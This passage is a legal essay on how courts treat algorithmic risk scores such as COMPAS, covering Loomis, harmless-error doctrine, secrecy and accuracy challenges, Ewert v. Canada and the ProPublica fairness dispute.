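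It is also doubtful that the score confirmed much, although Horne called it "simply corroborative". COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, which Horne had already taken into account, so the score may have made him more confident without giving him much new information. This overlap makes it easy for a judge to satisfy the duty to name other factors, because the arrests that raise the score are themselves a reason for the sentence.

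### The two concurrences

Two justices agreed with the result and wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that readers would misunderstand the ruling. The Court of Appeals had asked whether judges could rely on COMPAS, and she thought the main opinion used "rely" and "consider" as if they meant the same thing. By the dictionary definitions she used, to consider a score is to observe it and weigh it with other factors, while to rely on it is to depend on it or place full confidence in it. In her view, due process allows judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it for the sentence. She thought Horne had mentioned the score only in passing.

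Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the main opinion but would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to discuss its strengths, its weaknesses and its relevance to the particular defendant on the record. She acknowledged that trial judges are busy, but saw this discussion as part of their existing duty to explain a sentence. It would also give an appeal court something to examine.

She also criticized the Supreme Court for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS. The court had given no explanation, and she had dissented. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and had received few answers, and she thought the court "needed all the help it could get". The justices could have allowed for Northpointe's obvious financial interest, and the main opinion cited the company's publications anyway.

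Abrahamson's proposal would be easier to enforce than Roggensack's distinction. An appeal court can see from a transcript whether a judge discussed the weaknesses of a tool, but not whether the judge depended on the score or only weighed it. However, her second point raises a problem for the proposal. If the state's highest court could not find out how COMPAS worked, a trial judge with a full list of cases is unlikely to do better, and might read out the same standard paragraph at every sentencing.

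### Whether written warnings are enough

Wisconsin's public defenders were unhappy with the ruling. They noted in *2015-16 Term* that the developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for sentencing and would not disclose the algorithm.

An unsigned Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the required cautions would not make judges usefully sceptical. A judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders does not learn which studies, how strong the evidence is, or how far to discount the score. A careful judge might correct too little or too much. Judges cannot work out the right correction themselves, because the method is secret and most of them have no training in evaluating it.

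The comment also argues that judges face strong pressures to rely on risk scores despite the warnings. Legislatures, academics and senior judges had endorsed risk tools, and people tend to give expert-looking numbers more weight than other evidence. A judge may also unknowingly "anchor" on a score, starting from it and adjusting too little. Instead of warnings, the comment suggests excluding tools whose methods are secret, or restricting their use until researchers have studied them further.

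The case gives this criticism some support. The report Horne received already warned clearly that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still cited them in arguing for a sentence, and Horne cited them when he ruled out probation. One hearing cannot show whether warnings generally work, and experiments are a better guide. But the court treated the warning as evidence that Horne had used the scores properly, although the transcript suggests that he may have paid the warning little attention.

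The best defence of the ruling is that judges without a score would still have to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using experience and intuition that nobody can inspect either. Bradley quoted an earlier Wisconsin case that warned judges about conclusions on human nature that seem right at the moment. She also noted the American Bar Association's concern that sending low-risk offenders to prison with high-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. If judges could never look at a score, some people who could safely have stayed in the community might go to prison because they made a bad impression.

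Wall and colleagues also compared the case with federal sentencing, where a probation officer may give the judge a confidential recommendation on the sentence. Appeal courts have uniformly allowed this, as long as the defendant can see the facts behind the recommendation. Loomis could see most and perhaps all of the facts behind his score, so it would be odd to give him a right to see the formula that produced it when a federal defendant has no right to see the officer's recommendation.

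This is a good answer to the claim that due process always requires full disclosure, but a weaker defence of COMPAS. The argument from intuition assumes that the score improves on a judge's own prediction, and in 2016 nobody had completed a study of how well it worked on Wisconsin defendants. The court could also have allowed scores in general while requiring the state to use one that defendants could check. Wall and colleagues themselves pointed out that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed public tools, so defendants there could learn which factors counted and how much.

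### The US Supreme Court and afterwards

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In November 2016 the Court requested a response from Wisconsin, which it does in perhaps 2% to 3% of cases, according to On Point's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General* (2017), a post on the Wisconsin public defenders' blog. In March 2017 the Court took the even rarer step of inviting the views of the federal government, which was not a party.

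The government advised the Court against hearing the case. In the government's brief, Wall and colleagues said that risk scores at sentencing raise "novel constitutional questions" that might deserve the Court's attention in future, but they thought *Loomis* was a poor case for answering them. Nobody had established how COMPAS used gender, Loomis had conceded that racial bias was not directly at issue, and few other courts had yet considered the subject. They also thought any error by Horne in considering the score was probably harmless, because he had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

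The government also argued that Loomis's sentence was not based "even in part" on undisclosed information. This goes too far, since Horne had listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. More usefully, the government suggested that a secret score could raise due process concerns if the defendant could not see the facts that went into it, or if it fed into a sentencing grid or set a presumptive prison term. Under a grid or presumptive term, the score would have a fixed effect on the sentence unless the judge found a reason to depart from it.

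The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, without deciding whether the Wisconsin court had been right. The Wisconsin ruling remained in force, and the state's own courts had to enforce the limits it set.

The ruling gives them limited means of doing so. A defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and appeal courts start from a strong presumption that the sentence was reasonable. The required cautions may not help much either. Horne had not seen most of them, because the court had not yet written them, but the court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he would have imposed it anyway. If a later defendant's report left out the cautions, a court could uphold the sentence for the same reason.

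The court also left in place an earlier decision that allowed a broader use of COMPAS. According to On Point's summary of *State v. Samsa* (2015), a judge had treated the COMPAS section on a defendant's needs as a sign that he was dangerous, and the Court of Appeals found no error. Loomis challenged only the risk scores, so his case did not test that use. A judge who wanted to avoid the new limits could therefore try citing the needs section instead, although it may draw on many of the same facts as the risk scores.

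A Wisconsin judge who gave "the system recommended it" as the only reason for a prison sentence would clearly violate *Loomis*. If the judge also cited the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime, the sentence would probably be upheld on appeal, even if the score had changed the judge's mind.

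## Considering a score, relying on it and letting it decide

A Wisconsin judge may consider a risk score when sentencing but may not treat it as "the determinative factor". A determinative factor settles the outcome, but Justice Bradley used the term throughout the body of her opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* without saying when a factor does that. The term could mean at least four things, and the same sentence can be lawful under one meaning and unlawful under another.

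### Four meanings of "determinative"

A score might be determinative if it was:

- the only factor the official considered;
- sufficient by itself, so that the official would have reached the same result whatever else was in the file;
- the difference, so that the official would have reached another result without it;
- the default, so that the official would follow it unless someone gave a good enough reason not to.

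Suppose two judges each send a man with a risk score of 8 to prison, after discussing his offence and his record. The first man is a burglar whose case was borderline. His judge would have chosen probation without the score, but would never imprison a shoplifter just for scoring 8. The second man is a robber. His judge imprisons everyone who scores 8 or more, but would have imprisoned him for the robbery even without the score.

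The third defendant is a fraudster whose judge treats prison as the normal result for a score of 8 and asks the defence for a reason to depart from it. The defence lawyer has no persuasive reason to give. Even without a score, this judge would have imprisoned the man because of the size of the fraud.

| Was the score: | Burglar | Robber | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only factor? | No | No | No |
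| sufficient by itself? | No | Yes | No, a good reason could have displaced it |
| the difference? | Yes | No | No |
| the default? | No | No, the judge allowed no exceptions | Yes |

Under the first meaning, the rule is almost useless, because a judge can comply by mentioning the offence. The second and fourth meanings depend on what the judge would do in other cases, which we can rarely tell from a single transcript. The third is probably the one the burglar cares about.

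Bradley's reasoning fits more than one of these meanings. She pointed to the other factors supporting the sentence, which suggests the first, and to the trial judge's later statement that the score had made no difference, which suggests the third. The two can lead to different results because a judge can often lawfully choose either prison or probation on the same facts. The burglar's record could independently support a prison sentence even though he would have got probation without the score.

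Chief Justice Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it does not remove the difficulty. The burglar's judge relied on the score, however little weight it carried, if relying on something means depending on it, but not if it means placing full confidence in it. Bradley herself quoted an earlier Wisconsin ruling that a court is "free to rely on portions of the assessment". The EU's Court of Justice, interpreting data protection law, has instead asked whether the decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score.

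### One judge and 100 sentences

Suppose a judge sentencing 100 people would send 40 to prison without risk scores and 46 with them. The scores lead the judge to move eight people from probation to prison and two from prison to probation. In every case the judge weighs the score along with the offence, the defendant's record and other circumstances.

The score was therefore one factor among many in all 100 cases, and it changed the sentence in 10. An appeal court reading the transcripts would find 100 balanced explanations. Someone comparing the totals would see only six more people in prison, although 10 sentences had changed. If eight people had moved each way, the total would have stayed the same.

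Of the 46 people in prison, 38 would be there without the score. If nothing else distinguishes them, each has an 8 in 46 chance, or about 17%, of being there because of it. That would not be enough to win even if prisoners only had to show that this was more likely than not, and Wisconsin's standard of proof is higher. A prisoner with a minor offence and a short record would have a better argument than the average prisoner. But if the courts take the cases one at a time and can't tell them apart, all 46 will lose, including the eight who are in prison because of the score.

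### The dilemma and three replies

The score changed 10 of the 100 sentences, so it was determinative in those 10 on the third meaning. If it had changed none, reading it would have served no purpose. A rule that let judges consider scores but never let a score change the sentence would therefore allow scores only where they were useless.

A score can be useful without affecting the choice between prison and probation. Bradley's examples of permitted uses include decisions about drug testing, electronic monitoring and how often someone must report to an officer. But if a judge orders electronic monitoring because of a score, the score has made the difference to that decision, so the same dilemma arises over a less serious matter. A score could also make a judge more confident in a correct sentence, but that would be a modest benefit from a tool that courts hope will keep low-risk people out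 of prison.

A better reply is that the legal test should be how much weight a factor received, not whether the result would have changed without it. When a committee votes five to four, each member of the majority makes the difference, but nobody has more than one vote. In the same way, the burglar's judge may have given the score little weight and still have needed it to reach a decision. That test is probably close to what the Wisconsin court wanted, but it is hard to enforce because an appeal court cannot measure the weights in a judge's mind and has to rely largely on the judge's own description.

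Another reply is that ordinary evidence also changes the outcome in close cases. If a psychiatrist's report changed 10 sentences in 100, few people would say that the psychiatrist had taken over the court's role. It would be odd to allow the report this influence but deny it to a better-tested score.

Unlike a risk score, the psychiatrist has examined the defendant and can answer a lawyer's questions. Judges also hear from many experts, whose mistakes may partly cancel out, whereas a fault in a single scale may push borderline cases across the state in the same direction. These differences are good reasons to test a score and let defendants challenge it, but they do not justify showing judges a score and then forbidding them to act on it.

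The third reply is that the rule targets a habit of mind. On this view, a judge who stops thinking once the score appears breaks the rule, which requires them to remain ready to disregard it. This resembles the test for fettering in *British Oxygen* and is consistent with Bradley's expectation that judges will disregard a score that does not fit the defendant.

The robber's judge would breach it, but the burglar's would not. The fraudster's judge would comply as long as the invitation to give reasons was genuine.

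This is the most sensible reading of the rule, but a single sentencing decision is poor evidence of a judge's habits. Suppose 30 of the 100 people had high scores. If the judge imprisoned 24 of them and explained why the other six were different, the judge was probably still thinking about each case. Imprisoning all 30 would give more reason for doubt, even if the score had changed exactly 10 sentences in both scenarios. An appeal court that sees only one defendant's file will not notice the difference.

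### What a judge can know about the other outcome

Nobody can observe the sentence that the trial judge in *Loomis* would have passed without the score. His statement about it is evidence of what he believed, and there is usually no reason to doubt that such a statement is sincere. But if the judge in the example said the same thing to all 46 prisoners, it would be true of 38 and false of eight, and the judge might feel equally sure each time.

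The Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis* warned that a judge may anchor on a score without knowing it. Even an honest judge therefore can't tell by introspection whether they considered the score, relied on it or let it decide. Researchers can estimate how many decisions a score changes across a large group, but they can't tell from that estimate which people were affected.

A judge could provide better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment. In the example, these notes would identify the 10 people whose sentences changed, provided the judge took the provisional decision seriously. Some judges might give it little thought because they know a score is coming, and others might stick to their first answer out of pride. Even so, an appeal court would have a record made before the judge had to justify a final sentence.

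### Harmless error in the United States

Courts often let a decision stand despite a legal mistake if the mistake made no difference. This is sensible because nobody gains from repeating a long procedure to correct a trivial slip. But it requires the court to judge what would have been decided without the mistake, which nobody observed.

In American administrative law, courts normally send a flawed decision back to the agency under the 1943 *Chenery* ruling. But the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error, usually called harmless error, under which they overlook mistakes that did no harm.

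The conflict arose in the US Supreme Court case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette companies that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications. It then refused applications for flavoured products without considering the plans. The agency argued that this omission was harmless, because it had later read materially indistinguishable plans from other companies and refused their applications too.

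The Court acknowledged that harmless error, taken to its logical extreme, "might swallow the remand rule", the practice of sending flawed decisions back. It told the lower court to reconsider but, as The Regulatory Review reports, did not attempt a "complete answer". In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, published in Notice & Comment, the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley notes that the Court did give one example of when sending a case back may be unnecessary, which is when many factual findings support the decision and only one is unsound.

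An agency that relies on a bad score could use that example to protect itself. If officials list the score beside five other findings, the agency's lawyers can describe it as the one unsound finding, even if the score was what changed an official's mind. Bagley also found that courts excuse errors most often in immigration and disability cases, where the original decisions are sometimes poor. Agencies decide many of these cases, so they have an obvious use for scores.

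Bagley favours a fairly forgiving rule. He doubts that officials would become much more careless under it, because they cannot count on lawyers to rescue a defective decision later, and they want to protect their credibility and stay out of court. This is plausible for a single major regulation, but less reassuring for a score that officials use in thousands of small cases. If courts excuse each error separately, the agency may never lose a case that makes it change its practice.

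### The English bar on relief

Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires the High Court to refuse a remedy in judicial review if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. For claims filed before April 2015, judges could choose whether to refuse a remedy, but only where the outcome would inevitably have been the same. Lord Justice Singh (2025), in *Sophie Coulthard & Anor v Secretary of State for the Environment*, quoted an earlier explanation that the section is meant to avoid wasting time and public money on quashing a decision that the public body would very probably make again.

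The bar is high. In one case, a council closed an adult education centre without consulting its users. Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* describes the same result even with consultation as "possible, perhaps probable, but not highly likely", and the Court of Appeal quashed the closure.

In the 100-case example, 38 of the 46 prisoners (83%) would have received the same result without a score. In *Bradbury and BBNPA* (2025), the Court of Appeal rejected forecasting from such odds alone. A court that used it might call the same result highly likely and refuse all 46 a remedy.

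In that case, a planning committee had approved two farm developments before it received the required environmental assessments. Staff later completed the assessments, which required essentially the same conditions the committee had already imposed, so the mistake had not affected the decision. Lord Justice Lewis said judges should examine how the error affected the decision the authority actually made, rather than try to predict what the authority might otherwise have done. If they cannot tell what effect the error had, the test is unlikely to be met.

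A 2025 appeal on fettering shows how this can help a claimant. Ms Hippolyte, from St Lucia, applied to stay permanently in Britain under a scheme for Commonwealth citizens who had settled there before 1973 (the Windrush generation) and their children. The Home Secretary refused because Hippolyte had travelled repeatedly and so had not lived in the country continuously.

The High Court found that the Home Secretary had fettered her discretion by never considering an exception. It still refused relief because it thought she would very probably have decided against making one. The Court of Appeal reversed that refusal because she had given no evidence of what she would have decided, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) explains. Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, describes it as the first time an appeal court had overturned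 a refusal of relief on this ground.

The ruling would help a prisoner whose parole board had refused everyone with a score of 8 without opening the files. A court can seldom say how a board would have exercised discretion it never used. But the UK Human Rights Blog also concludes that public bodies should submit evidence early, probably in a witness statement, that the outcome would have been the same.

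A board member could give sworn evidence that the panel would have refused release even without the score, because of the prisoner's July telephone call. A court should treat this evidence as cautiously as any reason first offered after a claim begins. But if the court accepts it, the prisoner will normally get no remedy, even if the panel in fact followed the score.

Such evidence will often be easy to find, because the criminal record behind a high score is usually itself a reason to refuse release. The rule also gives more protection to an official who read the file and let the score settle a close case than to one who never opened the file, because only the first has reasoning to point to.

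Public bodies can sometimes defend a decision using work done after it was made. In *Coulthard*, ministers had banned XL Bully dogs without properly assessing how the ban would affect groups such as disabled people. A fuller assessment several months later supported the ban. The High Court therefore thought it highly likely that ministers would have made the same rules even after a proper assessment, and refused a remedy. A department that adopted a risk score without checking its accuracy might commission a study after someone sued, and argue that a proper check would not have changed its decision.

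Judges may disregard the bar for reasons of "exceptional public interest". In *Abid* (2017), an immigration case, a deputy judge thought the Home Office would almost certainly have detained the claimant anyway. She still declared that it had acted unlawfully, because the state should not base detention on "casual and careless risk assessments". In the dog case, Singh gave *Abid* little weight and rejected the idea that any category of case is automatically exceptional. But *Abid* is a useful model for disputes about scores because it shows how a court could declare a parole board's practice unlawful without guessing which prisoners the board would have released.

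## Challenging the score: secrecy, accuracy and group data

A parole board can read the whole file, weigh a score carefully and explain its refusal well, and still go wrong because the score was bad. A prisoner who attacks the score itself has three possible objections, each with its own remedy:

- The method is secret. A court can order the board to disclose enough for the prisoner to check the score, or to stop using it if the company refuses.
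- The tool predicts badly, or nobody has tested it on people like the prisoner. A court can order the board to test the tool, or declare that the board broke the law by failing to do so.
- The score describes a group, not this prisoner. The remedy is a fresh decision by someone who considers how the prisoner differs from the group.

A prisoner may win on one objection and lose on the others. For example, if a company published an untested formula, people could check the arithmetic but would still not know whether the score predicted anything.

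### Secret methods

In *Loomis*, Justice Bradley thought it was enough that the defendant could see his scores and check the 21 answers about his record. Around the same time, courts in Kansas, Idaho and Texas found that public bodies had disclosed too little. Only the Texas ruling clearly requires more disclosure than Loomis received.

The Kansas defendant, Walls, was due to get probation for making a criminal threat. The judge could place him under community corrections, instead of the court's own officers, only if he scored as moderate risk or above on a standard assessment called the LSI-R. He scored as high risk. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drink or drug problem, and asked to see the completed assessment. He received only the cover page, which gave scores under general headings. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that both a state statute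 and constitutional due process entitled him to the questions, his answers and the points for each one. He had not asked for proprietary material and the court excluded it from its order, so he won little more than Loomis already had.

The Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned funding for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Judge Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the state's budget software, which started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted dollars for each answer an assessor entered. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

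Some of the answers came from a copyrighted booklet in which the assessor scored tasks such as copying a circle. The assessor then transferred the points by hand to worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared lost sales and coached answers. Winmill held that this violated due process, because nobody could prove a mistake in a document that the hearing officer was not allowed to see. He suggested releasing only the scoring pages, under a court order to keep them confidential. This dispute was also about inputs, although the state had earlier called its formula a trade secret too, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The lawyers obtained an injunction requiring the state to publish the formula.

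From 2011 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' progress in standardised tests with the statewide average. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its code secret even from the district. The district did not check the scores, and teachers could not have checked their own even with perfect information about themselves.

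The teachers' union sued, and in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the federal court in Houston found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The scores also depended on one another. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

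Smith relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested. The district replied that due process could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

The facts explain part of the difference from *Loomis*. COMPAS also ranks people against others, but the reference group is fixed in advance, so a mistake about one defendant does not alter another's score. The Houston district had also built its dismissal policy around the scores, whereas Bradley found that Loomis's score had not determined his sentence. But Loomis, like the teachers, could not check the calculation. On that point Smith's reasoning is more convincing than Bradley's, and his remedy avoids the usual objection that disclosure would ruin the company.

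Smith's ruling has limited authority because he only refused to decide the claim in the district's favour without a trial, and no trial followed. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

### Proving that a tool is inaccurate

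The Houston teachers also argued that the scores were a poor measure of good teaching, and they lost. Under the constitutional test for this claim, it was enough that a policymaker could rationally think the scores would help. One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even if they produce only marginal results.

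The Idaho plaintiffs did better with a similar complaint. The state began with 3,512 records, but errors and missing data left only 733 for building its tool. Its own staff estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of people too little money. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they increased 62% of them. The state never checked how many budgets were too low, and it did not make the yearly adjustments it knew the tool needed. A manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

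Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process. The evidence was unusually strong, and much of it came from the state's own employees. He told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, rather than designing a better one himself. Idaho settled the case in 2016 by agreeing to develop a new system. The ACLU of Idaho reports that the state had still not introduced one by 2024, and that the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

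### Ewert v. Canada

A challenger who cannot prove that a tool is inaccurate may still be able to show that the agency should have tested it. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. The Correctional Service of Canada used tools that assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending, and considered the results when it set his security level, refused him escorted leave and decided whether to recommend parole. Ewert challenged five of these tools because their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people.

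He first complained in April 2000. The service admitted there were open questions and said it would get an independent opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it told him it was reviewing its tools, and the courts dismissed his first case as premature because of that review. When his second case came to trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

The trial judge relied on the psychologist Stephen Hart, who thought the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people but could not say whether the difference was tolerably small or profound. That uncertainty was enough for Ewert's statutory claim to succeed, but not his constitutional claim.

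The statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. Justice Wagner wrote that the question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps, not whether the scores were wrong. The service had known about the concerns since 2000. It had investigated some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. It could have researched these five as well, but it had not.

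Wagner also relied on a provision that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. If the service wanted to keep using the tools, it would at least have to study how well they worked for Indigenous prisoners, and might then have to modify or abandon them. He added that a faulty tool might also underestimate risk and endanger the public.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because Hart's evidence did not prove what either required. To show that the tools interfered arbitrarily with his liberty, Ewert had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting risk. For his equality claim, he needed evidence that they overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. As in Houston, using a tool could be rational even if its accuracy was doubtful.

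The court declared that the service had broken its statutory duty. Wagner stressed that the declaration did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one separately. Justices Rowe and Côté dissented. They thought the duty only required the service to keep accurate records, such as by recording a test score correctly, and would have left Ewert to seek judicial review of particular decisions.

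The majority's reading is more practical, because a corrections service can commission a study of its own prisoners and a prisoner cannot. It also reaches beyond risk scores, because the statute's duties apply to all of the service's activities, as Hill and Wolfe, lawyers at Aboriginal Legal Services, which took part in the case, point out. But the ruling depends on unusually helpful wording in the statute. Without such a statute, a prisoner in England might argue that a parole board did not inquire enough before relying on an untested score, though that standard leaves the board more room to decide what to check.

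Later research showed why testing matters. One common measure of a tool, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a comparison of two tools on Indigenous and white men convicted of sexual crimes.

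| | AUC, Indigenous men | AUC, white men |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Static-99R is a version of one of the five tools in Ewert's case. Its predicted rates of reoffending matched the actual rates among Indigenous men, and the researchers supported using it, although it ranked Indigenous men by risk somewhat less accurately than it ranked white men. Static-2002R overestimated Indigenous men's rates of reoffending, and the researchers did not support using it. But only 101 Indigenous men were in that part of the study, so a larger study might give a different result. Neither Ewert nor the service could have worked out by reasoning alone which tool would do better.

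### ProPublica, Northpointe and COMPAS

The best-known dispute over accuracy concerns COMPAS. In May 2016, two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether prosecutors had charged them with a new crime within two years. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) reports that 61% of those whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend did so, but only 20% of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to commit one.

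ProPublica's main finding was a difference between black and white defendants, shown in the first two rows below. Northpointe relied on the third.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not charged again, rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those charged again, rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated higher risk, charged again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that an official who sees a score does not yet know who will reoffend, and so needs to know how often people with that rating do. That rate was similar for both groups. The two measures are easy to confuse. Freeman, for example, describes ProPublica's figure for the share of reoffenders who had been rated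 low risk as the share of low-rated defendants who reoffended.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the two groups were charged again at different rates. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated high and 30% of those rated low reoffend. In the first group, the tool rates 60 people high, and 24 of them do not reoffend. Neither do 28 of the 40 rated low, so 24 of the 52 non-reoffenders (46%) were rated high. In the second group, the tool rates 30 people high, and 12 of them do not reoffend. Neither do 49 of the 70 rated low, so 12 of the 61 non-reoffenders (20%) were rated high. Each rating carries the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but non-reoffenders are much more likely to be rated high in the first.

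No tool can make all three rows of the table equal unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly. The dispute was therefore partly about which kind of equality matters, a question more data could not settle. Both sides also counted new charges rather than crimes. If the police were more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, that bias would not show in Northpointe's figures, which count a high-risk score as correct whenever a new charge follows.

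Studies of COMPAS mostly found moderate overall accuracy. Bradley's opinion in *State v. Loomis* cites a 2007 California study whose researchers could not recommend using it on individuals. A 2010 report for the same state found an AUC of 0.70, the conventional minimum, for general reoffending, but the violence scale fell below that. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services reported 0.71 for the New York probation scale that Lansing studied. At that level, the scale would rank a person who reoffended below one who did not about 29% of the time. Freeman notes that most of the studies Northpointe cited were by its own employees.

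A tool's validation does not last indefinitely or cover every use. A jail in New Mexico had validated COMPAS in 2020 for predicting misconduct in custody. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports that researchers tested it again after pretrial detention policy and the mix of people held there had changed. Neither study would show how well the tool predicts crime after release.

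### Testing COMPAS in Wisconsin

In *Loomis*, Bradley required background reports to warn judges that nobody had completed a validation study of COMPAS in Wisconsin. The corrections department had already announced a more limited step in its January notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). Norming ranks people against a Wisconsin reference group instead of a national one. It can change a person's risk band, but it does not show how many people in each band reoffend.

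The department's *Becky Young Community Corrections Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2020) still had a section on the "Northpointe Suite", so the department had not abandoned the company's software by then. It is unclear whether it has since replaced COMPAS or published an official validation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis that used the department's data, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that COMPAS validly assessed the risk of reoffending "on a general level". She still called for rigorous external validation, so the gap that Bradley identified probably remained eight years later.

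Wisconsin had had such delays before. CSG Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument* reports that when the department commissioned the study, its previous risk tool had last been validated in 1984. An agency has little reason to test a tool if judges may keep using its scores despite a warning that it is untested. *Ewert* puts more pressure on agencies, because an agency that knows of a credible doubt about its tool breaks the law if it does nothing.

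### Statistics about other people

Even a public, well-tested tool leaves the objection about group data. The prisoner with a score of 8 might put it like this:

1. The board may keep me in prison only for reasons that concern me.
2. My score shows how often other people with similar records were rearrested.
3. What other people did is not a reason that concerns me.
4. So my score cannot justify keeping me in prison.

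The argument appeals to a real sense of unfairness, because the prisoner would have the same score whether he resembled the 45 in every 100 who were not rearrested or the 55 who were. If the board misjudges him, he stays locked up, which is a more serious harm than an insurer overcharging a careful driver.

The usual objection to the third step is that human judgments about the future also generalise from past cases. In the earlier example, the board refused release partly because the prisoner had telephoned a former associate. The call is a fact about him, but it suggests danger only because the board believes that such calls often lead to crime. That belief comes from other people's cases, which the board has probably never counted. A psychiatrist who calls a patient dangerous also relies on what happened with earlier patients. If the board could never use facts about other people, it could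 make no predictions at all.

This reply defeats the argument as stated, but not every complaint behind it. The prisoner chose to make the call and can dispute what he meant by it, but he cannot now change his age at first arrest. A score also leaves out facts about the prisoner that may matter. If the board knows that he cannot walk unaided, people with his record who can walk are a poor comparison. A right to individual treatment is best understood as a right to have the decision-maker consider such differences, not as a ban on statistics. Bradley took much the same view in *Loomis*.

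The objection is stronger when the question is how much punishment someone deserves. Other people's later crimes may help predict what a burglar will do, but they do not make his burglary worse. In *Malenchik*, which Bradley drew on, the Indiana Supreme Court similarly distinguished the length of a sentence from the way the offender serves it. The trial judge had mentioned Malenchik's high score on the LSI-R, the tool later used on Walls. The court upheld the sentence because it rested on other grounds, but said scores should not count as aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

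Indiana's line is clearer than Wisconsin's, because a judge can usually tell the two questions apart. But it offers limited protection, because if a judge may use a score when deciding whether to suspend part of a four-year sentence, two people with the same total sentence could spend very different amounts of time in prison because of their scores.

In *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise* (2018), two defendants argued on appeal that judges had violated due process by considering risk scores in their background reports. The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide the question because neither defendant had raised it at sentencing. It held only that the judges had not abused their discretion by considering scores that appeared in the reports. Loomis, by contrast, had called an expert at a hearing in the trial court, which gave the Wisconsin court evidence to examine. A defendant who wants a ruling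 on group data therefore needs to object at sentencing and bring evidence about the tool, though few defence lawyers are likely to know much about it at that stage.

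## How scores change officials' decisions

Courts that allow risk scores usually assume that officials will treat a score as advice if they are told that is all it is. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made this assumption in *Loomis* when it addressed its doubts about COMPAS partly through written cautions. Researchers have tested the assumption in real courts and in experiments. They found three habits, each of which raises a different legal problem: some officials follow scores too readily, some ignore them, and some follow them mainly when they fit what the official already believed.

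Most of the field studies concern American judges who set bail or pass sentence, so they are only indirect evidence about parole boards and benefits offices.

### Automation bias

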